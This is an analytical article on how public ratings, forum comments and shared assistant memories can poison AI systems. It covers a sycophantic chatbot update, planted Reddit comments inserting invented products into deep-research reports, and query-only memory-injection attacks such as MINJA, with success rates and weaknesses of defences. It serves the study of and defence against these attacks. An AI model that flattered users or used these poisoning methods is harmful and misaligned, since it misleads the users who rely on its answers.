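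OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its automated tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. Those user trials use thumbs up and thumbs down among their measures. If people rate flattery highly, a model that has learned to flatter from their ratings will also do well in a trial that counts them. The expert testers were the better check here because they weren't relying on user ratings.

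OpenAI said afterwards it would add tests for sycophancy and block launches over behaviour problems, even when user trials looked good. It didn't say it would stop using ratings, which it still described as often useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

### False reports to Gmail

Operators of spam filters had to deal with malicious ratings years before chatbots were common. Gmail users can mark messages as spam or not spam, and Google uses these reports to train its filter. Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research team, described in *Attacks against machine learning* how some of the most advanced spam groups reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but didn't say how far any of them shifted the filter.

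He recommended limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply, for instance by giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. Before releasing a new filter, the operator should also run it alongside the old one on the same traffic and test it on a fixed set of messages that it has to classify correctly.

Such limits would make the attack on chatbot ratings more laborious, since Hillel and colleagues' attacker needed at least a hundred ratings on one subject. But the limits also encourage people to open fake (Sybil) accounts. Bursztein noted that restrictions on accounts and addresses had helped to create a busy black market in both. The fixed test set is good at detecting when a filter has become worse overall, but it would miss a false claim about a subject it doesn't cover.

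### What Meta learned from the public

The best evidence for using public feedback comes from BlenderBot 3, which Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes an improved version, BlenderBot 3x, built from a pool of more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. An automatic classifier with a somewhat arbitrary threshold flagged about 30% of participants as abusive or trying to provoke the bot. A small trial before the launch and press coverage had attracted much less of this behavior.

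The ratings were informative but noisy. Paid crowdworkers judged 90% of the answers users liked as good, compared with 83% of the answers nobody had rated. They also approved of 53% of the answers users had marked as nonsensical. Even people who were abusive in conversation often seemed to rate answers honestly.

In tests on a smaller model, adding all the bot's messages to the training data without sorting them raised the share of good answers only slightly, from 83.3% to 84.2%, and adding what the humans had written lowered it to 79.0%. Training directly on the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gave 85.1%. When the researchers instead trained a reward model on those ratings and used it to label all the bot's messages as good or bad, the share rose to 89.5%. A second reward model that also learned from crowdworkers and safety datasets gave 90.4%. These scores are only a rough guide,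 because the researchers also used the second reward model to score the answers.

For the full-size model, the researchers discarded positive examples from users who had written anything unsafe in their conversations. Crowdworkers then judged 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's answers good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. In later conversations, members of the public also rated it higher, giving a thumbs up to 3.47% of its messages, compared with 2.12% for BlenderBot 3, and slightly fewer thumbs down.

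It is much less clear how much of this came from the public's ratings. A reward model trained on about 23,000 crowdworker labels predicted the quality of an answer correctly 88.8% of the time. One trained on four times as many ratings from the public reached 80.7%, or 82.0% after the researchers removed the least reliable users. Training on both gave 89.2%, only 0.4 percentage points more than the crowdworker labels alone. The conversations may have been more useful than the ratings, because they showed the researchers what people say to a chatbot and gave the crowdworkers realistic material to label.

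*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for removing unreliable users. The method trains a model on part of the ratings, uses it to predict the rest, and drops users who disagree with the predictions too often. The researchers tested several versions on a small artificial dataset in which users labelled messages as safe or unsafe. The resulting classifier had an error rate of 4% when all users were honest, and 31% when half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Removing suspicious labels one by one lowered the error rate to 19%, and removing suspicious users as well lowered it to 12%. If the researchers had known exactly which labels were false, it would have been 8%.

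None of the filters helped against trolls who submitted only subtly offensive messages and marked every one as safe. The error rate was 21% without a filter and 28% with the filter that had worked best against ordinary trolls. Ju and colleagues suspect this was partly because nobody had labelled any messages of that kind correctly, so the model had no honest examples to compare them with. Ratings that promote a claim about an invented animal would probably be hard to filter too, because no honest user has ever asked about the animal.

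## Forum comments as evidence for AI search

A forum comment can change the answers of an AI system that searches the web if the system finds the page it is on. In simulations, adding about 13 words to one well-chosen page put an invented product or business into 22% to 37% of AI-written research reports. The real figure is probably lower, because the simulations left out moderators, who might delete such a comment. But false claims have already reached the public this way, including a Reddit group's story that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

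### How a research agent gathers its evidence

A deep-research agent is a program that answers a question with a long, cited report. Suppose someone asks one for the best Mexican food near Austin. The agent turns the question into several web searches, perhaps one for well-known restaurants and another for places that locals recommend. It collects the results, which may be whole pages or only snippets, the few lines a search engine shows with each link. It saves passages that look useful and often searches again to fill gaps. A language model then writes the report from the saved passages.

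An AI search agent uses the passages it retrieves as ground truth for a single report. The company that runs the agent did not choose the pages in advance, and many of them let readers post comments.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that the agents' searches often lead back to the same few pages, so running many searches may not protect a report from a single bad page. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from platforms where the public writes the content, and more than half of those were on Reddit. These shares would probably be lower for web questions in general, because the researchers chose topics where people often rely on community advice and where manipulation could be profitable, such as dating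 apps and antivirus software.

They measured how often a page comes up within a topic by its recurrence:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{questions on the topic for which the agent retrieves the page}}{\text{all the questions on the topic}}$$

OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video comparing two vacuum cleaners for all 11 versions of the question, so the video's $\rho$ was 1. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each system retrieved at least one public page for two or more questions. Co-STORM and STORM shared 37 of these recurring pages, so one comment could reach users of both.

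A comment on a page with high recurrence is therefore an unvetted write to the evidence for a group of questions. The commenter doesn't need to know how anyone will phrase the question or what the agent will search for. Because the page is already in the search results, they also don't need to get a new website there, which is hard enough to support a large industry.

Earlier research on poisoned retrieval, such as the 2024 attack PoisonedRAG, mostly studied closed document collections. Zhang and colleagues point out that such work usually assumes the attacker can already write to the collection, which is often unrealistic for a company's private documents. The assumption is more realistic for a forum, where anyone with an account can post.

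### Thirteen words on one page

The researchers placed a program between each agent and the search engine instead of posting anything online. Whenever a search returned the target page, and only then, the program added a short recommendation for something that doesn't exist, such as an invented restaurant or dating app. For each system and topic, the target was the public page that had come up most often in earlier, unaltered runs.

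In the main test, the agents saw only snippets. The addition was about 13 words, roughly half the length of a normal snippet.

| System | Runs in which the altered text reached the agent | Of those, reports that named the invented item | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two. For Co-STORM,

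$$0.606 \times 0.506 \approx 0.307$$

so the planted name appeared in about 31% of all runs. The paper's abstract makes the result sound stronger. It says that reports cited the planted content 38–51% of the time, but in the detailed results those figures are the share of reports that *named* the item, counting only runs in which the altered text had reached the agent. Citation is a separate measure, and Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it retrieved it.

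Some features of the test probably make these rates too high. The researchers added the words to the snippet itself, so an agent that found the page always received them. On a real site, the search engine selects which lines to show and may leave out a new comment. The researchers also picked their targets from records of the agents' own searches. Anyone can get such records for an open system by running it, but an attacker who targets a commercial product would have to guess the targets from ordinary search results. Finally, GPT-4o-mini wrote the reports. It is a small model from 2024, far behind current ones, and it is unclear whether a stronger model would be less likely to accept a lone recommendation.

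A second test dealt with the snippet problem by giving the agents full Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted text made up only 0.5–3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. The researchers altered three pages per topic, and the invented name appeared in 18–31% of all runs, compared with 33–46% when the agents got snippets from three pages. The surrounding discussion substantially reduced the attack's success but did not prevent it.

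Results also varied by topic. When the altered text reached the agent, an invented roadside-assistance company appeared in the report 45–100% of the time, depending on the system, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared 0–30% of the time. The researchers guess that the model treated an unknown coin as less credible than an unknown roadside-assistance company. Each topic had only 11 to 33 questions, so the rates for single topics are rough.

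The main test hardly worked for muscle-building and weight-loss supplements, because few public pages came up repeatedly. The researchers later tried 460 harder questions, adapted from Reddit posts about supplements and other compounds with little good evidence behind them. The altered text reached Co-STORM in 99 runs, and 46 reports, or 10% of the total, named a compound that doesn't exist. The paper describes these as recommendations, but the count covers any mention. In one example, the report said only that some users had switched to the fake compound and had better results, though someone deciding what to take could still act on that.

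The largest gap in the evidence is moderation, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test how long such comments would stay up. A comment has to stay up at least until the search engine indexes it. If moderators removed half of the comments before then, Co-STORM's 31% would fall to about 15%. The actual share removed could be much higher or lower, and it surely differs between a busy forum and an abandoned one.

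The researchers didn't test the attack on commercial agents because that would have required posting false content on the live web, which they considered unethical. Instead, they counted the agents' citations for the same 176 questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from public platforms, and OpenAI Deep Research took 0.4%, or three citations. Either agent may read pages that it doesn't cite, so the counts are lower limits on their use of public platforms. Gemini looks more exposed than OpenAI's agent, but nobody has shown how often a planted comment would affect either agent's answers.

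### Jokes, stunts and campaigns on the live web

The best-known case involved no attacker. In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, advised people to put glue in pizza sauce so that the cheese would stick. The advice came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Google wrote in its own account, *AI Overviews*, that the feature shows only information that top web results support, but this did not prevent the error because a top result was a joke. Google also described "data voids", subjects on which few good pages exist. When people asked how many rocks to eat, the summary drew on satire republished by a geological software company, because hardly anyone had written about the question seriously.

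In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain deliberately created a data void. He published a ranking of technology journalists by hot-dog-eating skill, put himself first, and cited a South Dakota championship that never took place. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. Futurism, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Some of the chatbots occasionally noted that the page might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it wasn't satire, which seemed to work.

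Germain posted on his own website rather than a forum, so there was no moderator to object. But almost nobody asks which journalist eats the most hot dogs, so a false answer does little harm. The simulated restaurant is more worrying because it appeared in answers despite competition from real pages about Austin's restaurants.

An AI search answer that was easy to manipulate once can be hard to change again. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a rival ranking with herself on top, but the AI tool she tried kept naming Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because his claim had by then appeared on other pages, including his own BBC article, where he said it was false. If he is right, the correction helped to keep the false answer in place. One failed attempt and one person's explanation are weak evidence of how AI search treats corrections in general.

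The moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental health treatments, said that companies were posting there to influence AI search. Many of these companies sold hormone therapy or peptides, short chains of amino acids that people take for supposed health benefits. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that the moderators banned new posts on both subjects, and TechSpot's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* added that discussion could continue only in weekly threads. The ban also prevented honest users from starting their own discussions on these subjects.

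The same forum's moderator told 404 Media about another thread, which shows how promotion can get past someone who checks a post only once. It began as a request for advice about cholesterol, with screenshots from an app. After other users replied, the poster edited the original message to add a link to the app. The moderator believed the app's makers were behind the thread and deleted it.

A third group posts false claims because it wants AI systems to repeat them. According to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, the Reddit group r/poisonAI began in January 2026 and has about 45,000 subscribers. Its members post invented news and hope to show how easily AI systems present falsehoods as fact. In June, members posted that Trump had died of rabies after the vice president bit him. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported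 that DuckDuckGo's AI search summary then gave rabies as his cause of death when users asked whether he was dead. The answer seems to have been corrected since.

This probably happened through retrieval rather than training. The posts gave 7 June as the date of death, and the OECD's incident database entry, *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), is from 25 June, which leaves little time to train and release a model. Many pages mention a living president, but very few say outright that he isn't dead. The story may have got through because there was something close to a data void around that exact question.

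### Would blocking public sites make the reports worse?

The simplest defence is to ignore pages that the public can write on. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM by blocking eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and repeating all 176 questions. Co-STORM didn't search for pages to replace the blocked ones. It found about 10 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports had two fewer citations on average.

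The researchers write in the abstract that blocking "degrades the quality" of the reports, but their measurements offer little support for this. An automatic grader scored the reports from 1 to 5 on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average fell from 4.30 to 4.26. A measure of how varied the sources were fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The researchers say that these measures aren't sensitive to the mix of sources, since the quality score mostly reflects how well the model writes. If so, the test can't show that blocking is harmless either. None of the four criteria measures whether the advice is correct or would help the person who asked.

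One can still reasonably argue that blocking forum comments loses useful information. People who have cancelled a Comcast subscription know which steps actually work, and the company has little reason to publish them. Co-STORM found 20 recurring public pages on that topic and none on weight-loss supplements, so any loss is probably concentrated in a few subjects, and an average over 176 questions would hide it. It would be better to test those subjects separately and ask people whether the report solved their problem.

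OpenAI's agent rarely cited public platforms, so a product may be able to manage with very few such citations. But the researchers didn't compare the quality of its reports with Gemini's, and they couldn't see what else the agent had read.

A list of blocked platforms also wouldn't have caught Germain's page, which was on his own site, and it would miss a small local forum unless someone added it. After the pizza answer, Google limited its use of user-generated content in responses that could give misleading advice, and it also limited satire. This narrower rule seems more sensible than a complete ban, because a bad tip about brunch does less harm than a bad tip about medication, but Google published no figures on how well it works.

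### Why planted comments are hard to filter

An operator could instead keep the public pages and have a language model check each one for signs of manipulation. Checking everything the agents retrieved would have added 33–61% to the number of model calls, while checking only the public platforms would have added a more manageable 7–11%. The researchers didn't report how many planted comments such a check would catch. It would also have to avoid discarding honest recommendations, which is difficult because a sincere customer's praise for a restaurant reads much like praise from the owner's relative.

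The researchers also tested filters that need less computation and look for unnatural text using perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts each next word. Some older attacks used text that a program had optimised to fool the search step, which made it garbled and so high in perplexity. But the planted comments in this study were more fluent than what people normally write on forums, so a filter that removed high-perplexity text would have removed more genuine comments than planted ones.

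Reversing the filter wouldn't help much. Given one altered snippet and one normal snippet, the best of the three methods would identify the altered one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. An operator who relied on it would delete many normal comments from people who write well.

The last defence they tried was to look for something odd in the finished report. They compared each poisoned report with a clean report on the same question and found the two more similar than clean reports on different questions within the same topic. Reports on the same question should be more alike anyway, so this comparison is not very informative. A fairer baseline would be two clean runs of the same question. An operator also wouldn't have a clean version to compare with, and one added sentence about a restaurant hardly changes a 500-word report.

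None of these tests required a second source before the report could name a business. Such a rule would presumably have stopped the invented restaurant, which appeared in a single comment and had no address, menu or reviews. It would do less against a real restaurant with bad food, or against someone with enough Sybil accounts to supply the second source. The researchers say they didn't cover every possible defence, so their conclusion that nothing stops the attack without lowering quality applies only to the methods they tried.

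### Relying on someone else's moderators

An operator that retrieves forum pages without checking them relies on the forum's process for approving posts, if it has one. Triedman made this point in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, saying that language models "export their trust to external content moderation strategies". His co-author Zhang added that the models treat a random Reddit comment almost the same as an article on a government website.

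Moderators might do this job quite well if they and the operator wanted the same things removed, but often they don't. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonAI because the group is clearly satire, which its policy on misleading content generally allows. That decision is fair for human readers, since the vice president's bite is unlikely to fool many. Reddit's rules worked as intended, but the posts still led to a false answer on another company's search page.

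Reddit does remove a lot of spam. It told AdNews that recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day and have reduced users' exposure to it by 20%. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure what share of planted comments stays up long enough for an agent to find. Deleting a comment also doesn't remove it from a report that an agent has already written.

Google has tried to discourage people from planting such content. On 15 May 2026 it extended its definition of search spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The earlier version, which Search Engine Land reproduced, mentioned only attempts to rank content highly. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reported that the change added no new rules and that Google called it a clarification.

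The penalties in Google's policy mostly affect websites, which may rank lower or disappear from the results. These penalties could deter a company from publishing fake rankings on its own site. They are less suited to a planted comment on Reddit, because the commenter doesn't own the site and demoting it would also lower the ranking of a great many honest posts. The policy also depends on intent. The pizza joke wouldn't count as spam under either wording, because its author wrote it about a decade before there were AI Overviews to manipulate.

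## Shared memory: when one user's conversation changes another user's answers

A user can change an assistant's answers to other people without posting on a forum if the assistant saves what users tell it and uses those notes in other people's conversations. In experiments, researchers acting as ordinary users altered a shared memory just by asking questions. In a later test, a few correct records on the same subject greatly weakened the attack. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the usual example of users corrupting an AI system through conversation, is weaker evidence than most accounts suggest, because many of its worst tweets were things users had told it to repeat.

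### What happened to Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist or sexist. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quoted a spokesperson who blamed a coordinated effort by some users to "abuse Tay's commenting skills". *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised two days after the launch.

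Later retellings usually present this as a case of learning. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, for instance, describes Tay as using people's responses to refine its conversational model, which would mean that every conversation wrote to a store shared by all users. Microsoft had encouraged this reading. According to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, the company promised on Tay's website that the bot would get smarter the more people chatted with it, so that the experience could be more personalised. But personalisation suggests private memory at least as much as shared learning.

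Tay posted many of the offensive tweets after users told it to repeat what they said. A bot can do that without storing anything, so these tweets show only that Microsoft let strangers dictate what its account posted. Outsiders still don't know whether the repetition was a built-in feature or something Tay had learned.

Tay also posted offensive tweets that didn't repeat a user's words. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. It may have learned this from other users that day or from text that Microsoft used before the launch. We would need to know how Tay answered the same question in its first minutes online to tell which. eWeek described Tay as parroting users first and then producing offensive tweets of its own, which is consistent with some learning from users but doesn't prove it. NIST cites Tay as a case of data poisoning, which may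 therefore be right for some of the tweets and wrong for many others.

### How a conversation becomes a memory

Present-day assistants store notes more deliberately. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four routes by which something an agent reads can end up in its long-term memory. The simplest is an explicit request, such as "remember that I use a wheelchair". An agent may also have a standing instruction from its developer to save anything relevant, in which case the model decides what qualifies. The third route is a summary, which the model writes and saves when a conversation ends or becomes too long for it to handle at once. Finally, some agents turn a completed task into a procedure that they follow next time.

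Memory systems also differ in what they store. Letta, an open-source system, keeps the whole interaction, while Mem0 extracts individual facts. Others save summaries or records of how they completed past tasks.

Most systems find stored notes by converting the notes and the new question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then retrieving the notes closest to the question. The details of retrieval affect which notes have any influence. *MemoryDojo* describes a run in which the memory system Graphiti had stored a planted text word for word, but its search returned only short facts about how things were related, which did not include the planted text.

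Dash and colleagues found nine weaknesses along these routes. The most basic is that agents typically save whatever the model decides to save, without a check. The model also can't reliably tell which source a statement came from once everything is in the same conversation. Summarising makes this worse because the instructions for it usually don't separate trusted from untrusted content. Developers' rules for saving are often vague. When an agent learns procedures, it may also treat every run that finishes without an error as proof that all the steps were right, so a bad step can become more firmly established each time the agent uses it.

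One study tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with 3,240 cases in which a web page, email, file or other outside source contained planted content. On average, OpenClaw saved the planted content 34% of the time and HERMES 67%. Saved content influenced a later session in 17% of cases for OpenClaw and 65% for HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

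The difference comes mostly from design. HERMES saves more freely and loads its saved notes into every new session, relevant or not. OpenClaw searches its notes only when the model triggers a search. The type of attack most like a passenger's false report was a plausible statement with no instruction in it. HERMES saved 65% of these statements, and OpenClaw saved 8%.

These statements were also hard to filter. The researchers tested four programs designed to detect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). The best one caught 84% of attacks that contained recognisable commands or patterns, but only 43% of those that looked like normal content.

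The success rates don't transfer directly to a public assistant. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. The study also excluded attackers who talk to the agent directly and memories shared by several users.

### Who a bad note can hurt

If each user has a private memory, a bad note mostly hurts its owner, but it can also hurt others when the assistant acts on the owner's behalf. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an email claiming that a colleague has a new address. The assistant saves the address and later sends the colleague's mail there, which also harms the colleague and anyone mentioned in the mail.

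Shared memory lets one user's input affect everyone else's answers, but there are sensible reasons to use it. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital agent that looks up patient data for doctors and nurses. A query that worked for one of them is a useful example for the next. Such a team is also small enough for its members to know each other, unlike the customers of a tram network.

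It is unclear how many consumer assistants share memories between strangers. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this design common and give ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example. They seem to have misread the setting. Its name suggests that conversations, like ratings, can affect other people by helping to train a later model, not that one user's notes appear in another user's chat.

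### MINJA: altering a shared memory by asking questions

Dong and colleagues tested whether an ordinary user could corrupt a shared memory without editing it directly. In their attack, called MINJA, the attacker can only ask the agent questions and read the answers. They tried it on three agents: one that looked up patient records, one that shopped on a simulated website and one that answered exam questions.

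Each of these agents saves a user's question and its own reasoning, then retrieves three to five similar records as worked examples when a new question arrives. Suppose an attacker wants questions about patient A to bring up patient B's prescriptions. The attacker asks about A and includes a false reason for looking under B. The agent repeats that reason in its own reasoning, and the system saves the exchange as an example. In later exchanges the agent copies the false step from these records, so the memory fills with normal-looking questions about A paired with reasoning that looks under B.

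The researchers mixed 10 or 15 attacking questions with 30 to 50 harmless ones and repeated this for nine targets per agent and dataset. On average, 98.2% of the attacking questions left a corrupted record, and 76.8% of later questions about the target then followed the false reasoning. The second rate ranged from 57% for swapped patients to 99% for one version of the shopping agent. Performance on other questions was almost unchanged for the medical and shopping agents but fell by 10 percentage points for the exam agent.

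The medical and exam agents saved every exchange. The shopping agent saved only tasks that had gone well from the user's point of view, such as buying the right item. This works somewhat like an approval step, but it offers little protection when the user judging the result is the attacker.

Screening the questions with GPT-4o had mixed results. A prompt written for this attack caught 131 of 135 attacking questions on one set of patient records but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. A general prompt caught 53 of the 135 shopping attacks, but on the patient records it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions, which would make the agent nearly useless to the staff.

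There are good reasons to doubt that MINJA would work this well in practice. The medical agent started with only four correct records in memory, and the other two agents started with none. Sunil and colleagues repeated the patient attack on GPT-4o-mini with an empty memory and got a similar success rate of 62%. When they first stored six correct records, two of them about the targeted patient, the rate fell to under 7%. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, it fell from 53% to zero.

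But their test was a weak version of the attack, using one pair of patients and only two to four attacking questions. Their system also matched questions by spelling rather than meaning, which favoured correct records that mentioned only the first patient. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% on one set of patient records but stayed above 80% on the other medical dataset and the shopping site. Correct records probably help most when they closely resemble the question under attack.

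Torres and colleagues object to MINJA for a different reason. They call its attacker impractical because an attacker would need another person's login to talk to that person's assistant. That objection is fair for a personal email assistant with a private memory, but it doesn't apply to the transport authority's assistant, which anyone can use through the website.

### Newer tests, and what defences cost

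Later studies mostly plant content in something the agent reads. *MemoryDojo* appended a single text to the result of one tool call, then let the agent continue with other tasks. With a recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna, the planted behaviour appeared in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. When the researchers used a second model to tune the text to each system, the rate rose to between 30% and 71%.

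Existing memories also weakened this attack, most of all in Letta. The tuned text had worked in half of Letta's runs, but it never worked in a harder test with mixed tasks and about 50 conversations already stored.

The same experiments show why a bad note can be hard to remove. An agent that acts on a planted note may save a record of what it did, and that record becomes a second copy. In the A-MEM system, about 40% of the retrievals that returned planted content included such a copy, rising to about 63% with the tuned text. Deleting only the original note would have left these copies in place. Restoring the memory to the day before the note was planted would remove them, but in a shared memory it would also erase everything useful that other people had added since.

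Torres and colleagues tested five memory systems with four models, using false or misleading emails and calendar invitations. The agents saved about 98% of the planted messages and acted on about 60%. ExpeL was generally least affected, probably because it treats memories as examples of past work rather than as facts.

The researchers then added a check before saving. The simplest version asked a model whether the note would be useful later, and with GPT-5.4-mini it let through about 97% of the planted notes. This is to be expected, since a colleague's new email address would be useful if it were real. The strictest version scored each note on seven points, including its potential for harm and the trustworthiness of its source, and used a second model to look for signs that the first had been manipulated. It let through 15% on average with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which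 applied the checklist poorly.

A second check, made when the agent retrieves a note, brought the attacks' overall success rate below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama. The agents remained almost as useful. In the system the researchers report in most detail, a score for how closely answers matched the correct ones generally fell by 0.01 to 0.04, and the agents mostly still chose the right tools. But the researchers measured this on an invented working week, and their attackers didn't know about the defence or try to get around it.

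The checklist ranks whatever the user says as the most trusted input and whatever outside strangers say as the least trusted. It would need a major change before a public assistant could use it, because the users of an assistant like the one on the transport authority's website are themselves outside strangers.

### One report of a closed station

Suppose a passenger arrives at Canal Street station at 08:05, finds the gates shut and tells the transport assistant that the station is closed. In fact someone was late opening one of the two entrances. The assistant summarises the conversation and saves "Canal Street station is closed".

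If all passengers share one memory, this note can reach the next person who asks for a route through Canal Street. The authority's own entry still lists the station as open, but that may not help much. The station could have closed after the entry was written, so older records of trams stopping there don't contradict the note the way a correct patient record contradicts a swapped one. The assistant may well send the passenger on a long detour. To use invented figures, if passengers asked 300 relevant questions a day, 60% of the answers drew on the note, and nobody deleted it for two days, about 360 answers would be wrong.

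If each passenger has a private memory, only the woman who reported the closure gets the detour. She may keep getting it for weeks, because the note has no end date and nobody else sees it. Everyone else hears that the station is open. They would have heard the same thing if the whole station really had been closed, until the staff updated the entry.

Reviewed promotion combines the two. The assistant saves the note to her private memory immediately and proposes it for the shared store. A clerk calls the station and adds the closure to the shared store only if the staff confirm it.

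| Design | Other passengers, if she is wrong | Other passengers, if she is right | The passenger herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared memory | Hear that the station is closed until someone deletes the note | Hear about the closure at once, and perhaps long after it ends | Hears the same as everyone else |
| Private memory | Hear that it is open | Hear that it is open until staff update the entry | Hears that it is closed until someone removes her note |
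| Private memory with reviewed promotion | Hear that it is open | Hear about the closure once a clerk confirms it | Hears that it is closed until the clerk's decision updates her note |

If the clerk rejects the proposal, the system should also correct or delete the private note, or the passenger will keep avoiding a station that is open. The last cell depends on this step, which designers could easily forget.

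The clerk also needs to see the passenger's original message, so that mistakes in the saved note are easy to spot. The passenger may have written "the gates on the north side are shut, so I think it's closed", and the summary dropped both the location and her doubt. Her message could also contain details that shouldn't go into a shared store, such as which clinic she was travelling to, so the clerk should commit a new statement about the station rather than her words. The entry should have an expiry time, since even a correct report of a closure is wrong once the station reopens.

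None of these studies tested this arrangement with human reviewers. The closest support comes from Dash and colleagues, who recommend recording each memory's source and quarantining entries from untrusted sources. Dong and colleagues point out that separate private memories aren't a complete barrier either, because an attacker can hijack someone's account. That would expose one passenger's notes, but the attacker would still have to get past the clerk to change the shared store.

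A clerk who reviews notes one at a time can miss a problem that comes from several notes together. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) presents an attack built from tasks and memories that each look harmless on their own, and *MemIncept* uses a set of innocent-looking questions in a similar way. At Canal Street, a passenger might propose a note that the north entrance has the only lift. The note is false but harmless while the north entrance is open, so a busy clerk might approve it without checking. A month later, another passenger correctly reports that the north entrance is shut for repairs. The clerk confirms and commits this report, and the assistant starts telling wheelchair users that they can't use the station.

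## Community Notes: public proposals approved by raters who usually disagree

Community Notes lets members of the public propose corrections to posts on X, formerly Twitter, but X shows a note only after other users rate it helpful, including users who usually disagree with one another. These raters do the job that the clerk did in the Canal Street example. The notes they approve seem to be mostly accurate, but they have approved only about one in twelve, and a true note that one political side dislikes may never appear. AI programs have been writing notes alongside people since September 2025, and by June 2026 one of them was producing about half of the notes that X displayed.

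### From proposal to display

To join, a person needs an X account more than six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record on the site. New members start by rating other people's notes and must earn the ability to write their own. A note is a short text that adds context to a post and usually cites a source. Raters mark it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the scoring program counts as 1, 0.5 and 0.

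Every note starts with the status "needs more ratings". If it reaches "helpful", everyone who sees the post also sees the note. In practice, a note needs at least ten ratings to reach "helpful", while five can be enough for "not helpful", according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Miller, Baxter and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, so these are the company's own figures.

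Writing a note is therefore only a proposal. A formula applied to the ratings decides whether to commit it.

### How the formula finds agreement

Suppose 1,000 people rate two notes, 900 from one political side and 100 from the other. Note A pleases 90% of the larger side and 10% of the smaller, while Note B pleases 60% of each.

| | Larger side (900) | Smaller side (100) | Plain vote | Sides counted equally |
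|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 82% | 50% |
| Note B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A wins a plain vote easily, but B wins if each side counts the same. Community Notes aims for the second kind of result. It has no list of who belongs to which side, so it has to infer this from how people have rated other notes. The model, as Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, set it out, is

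$$\text{predicted rating} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $i_u$ is the rater's leniency, $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The program looks for the values that bring the predictions closest to the real ratings. If a rater and a note lean the same way, the last term is positive, so the model puts some of the good rating down to shared politics and credits the note with less helpfulness. In the version of June 2025, the basic rule was to display a note if $i_n$ was above 0.4 and $f_n$ was between −0.5 and 0.5.

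To apply this to the example, place the larger side at a viewpoint of +1 and the smaller side at −1, ignore leniency, and set $\mu$ to 0.17, the value the algorithm found in X's real data. For note A,

$$0.9 = 0.17 + i_n + f_n \qquad 0.1 = 0.17 + i_n - f_n$$

which gives a helpfulness of 0.33 and a viewpoint of 0.4. Note B has a helpfulness of 0.43 and a viewpoint of zero. B appears and A doesn't, although 820 people liked A and only 600 liked B. A would still fall short, at 0.38, if every one of the 900 had liked it.

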